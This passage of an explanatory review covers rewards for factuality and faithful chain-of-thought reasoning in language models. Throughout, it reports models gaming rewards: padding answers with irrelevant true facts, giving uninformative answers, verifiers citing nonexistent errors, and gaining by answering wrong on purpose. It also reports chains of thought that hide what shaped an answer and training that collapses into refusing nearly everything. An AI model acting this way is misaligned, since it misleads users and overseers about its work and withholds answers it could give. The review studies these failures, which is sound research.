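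Adding the third outcome halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the simpler reward. The difference was larger without documents. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the simpler reward raised wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the reward with three outcomes cut them to 20.5% and left right answers almost unchanged, at 31.0%. The model also learned where to abstain, declining to answer 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. Its accuracy in school mathematics, which was not part of the training, rose slightly.

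The reward for abstaining controls how cautious the model becomes. If it is r, and right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
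| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The recommended reward for abstaining is 0 because it gives the highest score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also gives no credit for abstaining. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Later methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search the web, sets the basic reward at one minus the model's estimated chance of being right, so abstaining on a question it gets right 10% of the time starts with a reward of 0.9. The training procedure lowers the reward if the model begins to abstain too often overall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a useful clarification after the refusal, so a bare "I don't know" gets a smaller reward than one that explains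 what is missing.

### When the penalty silences the model

A penalty for errors can also push a model into declining almost everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. If a correct answer earns 1, an error loses 4.5 and declining earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 82%, so it should answer the first half and decline the second. But if it answers everything, as many models initially do, its average reward is 0.55 − 4.5 × 0.45, or about −1.5. Training may then make it less likely to answer any question before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart.

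Once the model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If p is its probability of answering, the effect of the reward on that probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model, to prevent such changes, but Che and colleagues prove that its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

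The collapse also occurred in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

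The researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide with its first token whether to answer or decline. Ordinary training may be less fragile. With a penalty of 1, as in TruthRL, answering every question in the example above would earn 0.1 on average, so training would not push the model towards declining to answer.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not make a model more careful. Suppose a group has 15 abstentions and one wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the wrong answer an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, training behaves as if every penalty were 1, so the confidence threshold for answering becomes 50% instead of the 90% that a penalty of 9 should produce.

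Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence c. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system withholds answers with low confidence only once it is in use. The first term is necessary because a model could otherwise gain by being deliberately wrong. If it has a 30% chance of being right and reports 0.3, the rest of the formula gives it 0.79 on average, but a certain error with a reported confidence of 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and the deliberate error still earns 1. In their experiments, this method raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered together. They read the confidence from the model's activations, so they did not test whether a model could learn to state it reliably in words.

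### Gaming a factuality score

A long answer can't be marked simply right or wrong, so a model has more ways to raise its score without becoming more truthful. If the reward is the share of claims that a search supports, one safe sentence can score higher than a detailed biography. Adding a reward for detail lets the model raise its score by padding its answer with correct but irrelevant facts. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

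To close both loopholes, they combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

Here T is the number of claims and F the number that the search supports. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations and tested it on six sets of prompts, using different models for the evaluation than for the reward:

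| What the reward includes | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The judge rated the model with the highest share of supported claims lowest, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. The relevance term prevented most of this padding but slightly reduced accuracy. The check depends on the quality of the judge, though, and a language model's general preferences had increased hallucination when Chen, Asai and colleagues used them as the whole reward. Humans did not validate the relevance judgements or the factuality scores, because doing so would have cost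 an estimated $4 per response.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a simpler reward: 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A single contradiction therefore reduces the reward to 0, however many true statements the answer contains. Training with this reward reduced Qwen3-8B's share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims it removed were wrong.

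On short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward of 1 as a right answer, so a model trained only to maximize the reward would decline every question. The KL penalty has to prevent this, and it mostly did on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required the model to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not forgotten the facts it now declined to give. But when they made the KL penalty too weak, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers.

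The verifier also checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that none of the retrieved pages mentions can still earn the full reward. The later evaluation was stricter for long answers and counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

Reasoning models may need training on feedback more than other models do. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims was about 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for a similar model without reasoning training. They suspect that the reasoning models were trained for mathematics and code with too little attention to factuality. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes adding a reward for factual reasoning steps.

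### What developers disclose

OpenAI has reported large improvements in its own models. According to Peters, a reporter at *The Verge*, the company found internally that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that, after an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol gave responses with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant.

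The August update also made answers shorter, which lowers this figure even if the model is no more reliable. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with five claims has a 23% chance. Halving the length would therefore lower the figure by about 44%. Shorter answers alone would explain the whole 68% fall only if they shrank from ten claims to fewer than three, so the model probably became more accurate too. Counting the correct claims per answer would help show how much more accurate it became.

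The models in these comparisons can also differ in their training data, size and use of search, as well as in their rewards. The published experiments on small models are more informative about causes, because researchers trained the same model with different rewards. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 said that training aimed to improve browsing and reduce errors when the model relied on its own knowledge, but did not specify the rewards used.

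OpenAI has published a ranking that places a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, so a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9 would both satisfy it.

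## Can feedback make reasoning faithful?

Feedback can correct many faulty inferences, because a critic can read the steps and judge whether they lead to the answer. It is less reliable at making a chain of thought show how the model actually reached its answer, since that depends on calculations the critic can't see. Penalizing wrong answers solves neither problem, because it ignores the steps.

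### Rewarding the steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome and process feedback on school maths. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human raters then looked for bad steps behind the right answers. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| How the model learned | How it picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a bad step |
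|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, then rewards for steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Models trained to imitate human reasoning steps got about as many answers wrong as models rewarded for right answers, but they made far fewer reasoning errors on the way to their right answers. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. One of the error rates, 12.4%, would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters found one, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

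Although the reward model was trained only on final answers, its scores for individual steps agreed better with human judgements of those steps than with its training labels. Reinforcement learning with this reward model cut the share of right answers with a bad step to 5.5%, even though the language model had seen only five human solutions, all in its prompt. In school maths a bad step probably seldom leads to the right number, so the reward model has to detect bad steps to predict whether an answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to these problems.

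Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels. People marked the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error, which produced about 800,000 labels. A process reward model learned to predict them. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

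Ten steps scored at 0.98 each multiply to a solution score of 0.82. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 multiply to 0.27, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

This model's top-ranked solutions had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical sets, with the large process reward model supplying the labels instead of humans. Process feedback again produced better results than outcome feedback.

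However, Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, and they did not train the model that wrote them. Their result shows that checking steps helps find correct answers. The evidence that checking steps also makes the reasoning itself sounder comes from Uesato's smaller study.

### After human labels

DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also concluded that using a model trained to judge steps leads to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports such behaviour with a reward model for helpfulness. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes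 that process reward models also tend to fail on problems harder than their training problems. *FaithRL* (2026), a later method that rewards faithful steps, increased their share by 31.1% on familiar kinds of task but only 6.5% on unfamiliar ones.

A reward for the final answer is no use for a proof, which has no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

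1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|

This had a loophole. If an expert had given a proof 0, the verifier could earn full marks by also giving it 0, even if the error it described did not exist. The researchers closed the loophole by training another model to check whether the described errors were real, and multiplying the reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though this was measured with the same checking model.

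They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the proof was worthless, the model could still earn 0.24 by describing the proof's flaws accurately, but it earned nothing by calling the proof complete. With a lot of computing power for repeated checking and revision, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who assessed its proofs.

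A proof checker can replace the human labellers. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first one Lean rejected were labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. This produced 152,005 labels without human annotation. A small verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on Lightman's human labels reached 60.3%.

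The verifier trained on the new labels lost to the one trained on human labels on one of the four outside benchmarks, by 74.9 to 83.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt and no special training, beat both verifiers on all five tests. Some of the new labels are also wrong, because a sound step can fail in Lean when its formal version is faulty. The researchers removed the failures that seemed purely formal, but Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error they kept and judged 13 in each class sound.

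*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of reasoning steps is as easy to game as a learned judge of answers. It proposes checking each operation with a program instead, which works only where someone can define a valid step in code.

### Letting a solver derive the answer

Another approach is to have an external solver derive the answer instead of the language model. In Faithful CoT (Qing Lyu and colleagues, 2023), the model translates a question into a program with comments in ordinary language, and an interpreter or other solver runs it to get the answer. Logic-LM does the same with logical formulas, and gives the model the solver's error messages so it can fix a faulty translation.

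The solver applies fixed rules, so its answer always follows from the program. Nothing similar guarantees that the program matches the question. Take the problem "Ben has 12 apples, three fewer than Ana. How many does Ana have?" A model misled by the word "fewer" might write:

ben = 12

ana = ben − 3

The program runs without an error and returns 9, although the right answer is 15. The solver has only the program, so a person or another model has to compare it with the English sentence. Lean likewise checks a finished proof only against its formal statement, so that statement still has to be compared with the English.

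A solver also only partly solves the problem of false accounts. The program accurately shows how the answer was derived, which an ordinary chain of thought isn't guaranteed to do. But it doesn't show why the model wrote that program. If a professor's opinion led the model to enter Göttingen as Noether's birthplace, the solver would correctly derive option A from that entry, and the derivation wouldn't mention the professor.

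### What rewards for right answers do to the account

Rewards for right answers don't ask a model to report what influenced it, but they can change how often it does. The Anthropic researchers who planted hints in 2025, Chen and colleagues, found that this training helped at first and then stopped helping. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the pattern in two small reasoning models, using the same g-mean² score as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Average gains on science, code and general questions were:

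| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early column shows the best score in the period, so it probably exaggerates the gains somewhat. Still, the benefit clearly depended on the training questions, not simply on ability. Xiong and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the answer depending more on the chain. A model that attends more to a prompt may well mention a hint in it more often.

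A more alarming figure is that rewards for right answers lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Basu and Chakraborty quote it in their paper on reasoning rigidity, but it comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who compared versions of two models with 7 billion parameters at different stages of training:

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After imitating examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
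| After imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |
| After reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | n/a |

MiMo lost 13.7 points in the last stage, and Olmo lost 10.5. Applying reinforcement learning directly to MiMo's base model lowered its result by less than one point, so the rewards alone can't explain the losses.

The score also has little to do with whether a model admits using hints. Han and colleagues insert flawed reasoning for a wrong answer at the start of the model's chain and let it continue. The model counts as faithful only if it explains any switch in position and its reasoning or answer differs from what it produced without the insertion. A model that spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer is therefore scored as unfaithful, because nothing changed. Training that made a model harder to mislead could lower its score. Across the 12 models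 in the main test, though, most failures were unexplained switches, which are real breaks in inference. These were comparatively rare when nobody had tampered with the chain.

In Basu and Chakraborty's own results, by contrast, the models they class as trained by reinforcement learning depended most on their written steps. But they compared different models, not one model before and after training. Two of the models in that class also appear to be DeepSeek's distilled versions, which learned by imitating R1's outputs.

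Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards based on the answer, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training. Causal importance is how much the probability of the answer changes, on average, when they cut the chain of reasoning short. Sufficiency is whether another model reaches the same answer from the chain alone as from the chain and the question together.

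Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 points better on average than one trained to reason. Chains of reasoning evidently weren't necessary on those tasks, so the reward didn't train the model to write useful ones.

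On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers had the model imitate 64 chains from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, with similar accuracy and without examples to imitate. The gains remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the chains, which could have raised the sufficiency score on their own.

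Reinforcement learning after imitation improved the chains in these experiments but made them worse in Han's. The two studies used different measures, models and tasks, so neither result supports a general rule about outcome rewards. Neither of Yu and colleagues' measures detects an unmentioned hint, because a chain could determine the answer and be perfectly clear while leaving out the professor's opinion that shaped it.

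### Removing an influence or admitting it

One remedy for hidden influences is to train a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing hint. Pres and colleagues cite work on this by James Chua and colleagues, among others. In 2025, Miles Turpin and colleagues instead trained models to state such influences in their chains of thought.

The standard faithfulness score makes these remedies hard to compare. In the earlier example, a hint changed 200 of 1,000 answers and the model admitted it 50 times. The two kinds of training might have these effects:

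| Training | Answers changed by the hint | Admitted | Hidden | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Same answer with and without the hint | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Admitting the hint | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Training a model to give the same answer with or without the hint leaves the score at 25%, but it removes nine tenths of the hidden influences and most of the bias. Training it to admit the hint raises the score to 90% but leaves 200 biased answers that readers have to discount. Training a model to admit the hint is the better choice when an influence is legitimate or can't be removed, as long as the training also includes hints that made no difference. Otherwise, a model could score well by saying that the professor influenced every answer.

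Training a model to give the same answer with and without the hint also has a weakness, because a model that answers Göttingen both times is consistent even if that answer is wrong. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

They propose a more general objective, which adds a term for self-consistency to the ordinary one:

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ

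Here φ is 0 if a model's responses to related questions are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much φ counts. Suppose a model states in its chain of thought that it rejected a loan application only because the income was too low. If the model still rejects the application when the trainer raises the income, φ is −1.

Training can remove that penalty by making the model state its real reason or by making it actually base its decision on income. Either change makes the explanation true, but the second also changes who gets a loan. Pres and colleagues treat these as separate goals. They also concede that a model could avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they would keep rewarding helpfulness too. It is still unknown whether the constraint would make the model worse at other tasks.

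Their work is a proposal, and similar experiments are at an early stage. Basu and Chakraborty describe a method by Hase and Potts that rewards a chain of reasoning if it helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. They also tried their own reward for steps whose removal changes the answer, but only with 200 problems and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They compared average rewards, which doesn't establish that the chains became more faithful.

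### A critic sees the text

Most feedback on reasoning comes from a critic that reads the question x, the chain c and the answer a, and returns a reward R(x, c, a). A model that calculates a triangle's perimeter and one that has memorised it can write the same derivation and answer, so such a critic must give both the same reward. The reward can improve the written derivation, but it can't directly favour a model that used the derivation to reach its answer.

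This matters less for breaks in inference, where we are judging the text itself. But even there, a reward can fail to favor coherent reasoning. Han and colleagues applied a reward for reasoning steps, taken from the open-source project Open-R1, to outputs from four DeepSeek models. Incoherent outputs scored higher on average (0.67) than coherent ones (0.63).

When a model's account of its reasoning is false, feedback may only make the text look better. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They changed the prompt and did not train the model, but training can have a similar result. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports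 that giving credit only for right answers with a consistent chain made training collapse onto shortcuts. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding models for satisfying a monitor made their chains less informative.

A text-based reward may still change the model's computation. Calculating may be the easiest way for a model to write correct steps for thousands of unfamiliar triangles, and the tokens it writes then feed into its answer. Such a change is more likely on hard problems than on easy ones.

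Altering the question avoids part of the difficulty, because it tests what the model does as well as what it writes. Two models that write the same chain of thought about a loan can behave differently when the income changes, so a trainer can reward them differently. But the trainer has to choose what to alter, so a model trained to disclose professors' opinions might still fail to mention that it favours whichever option comes first.
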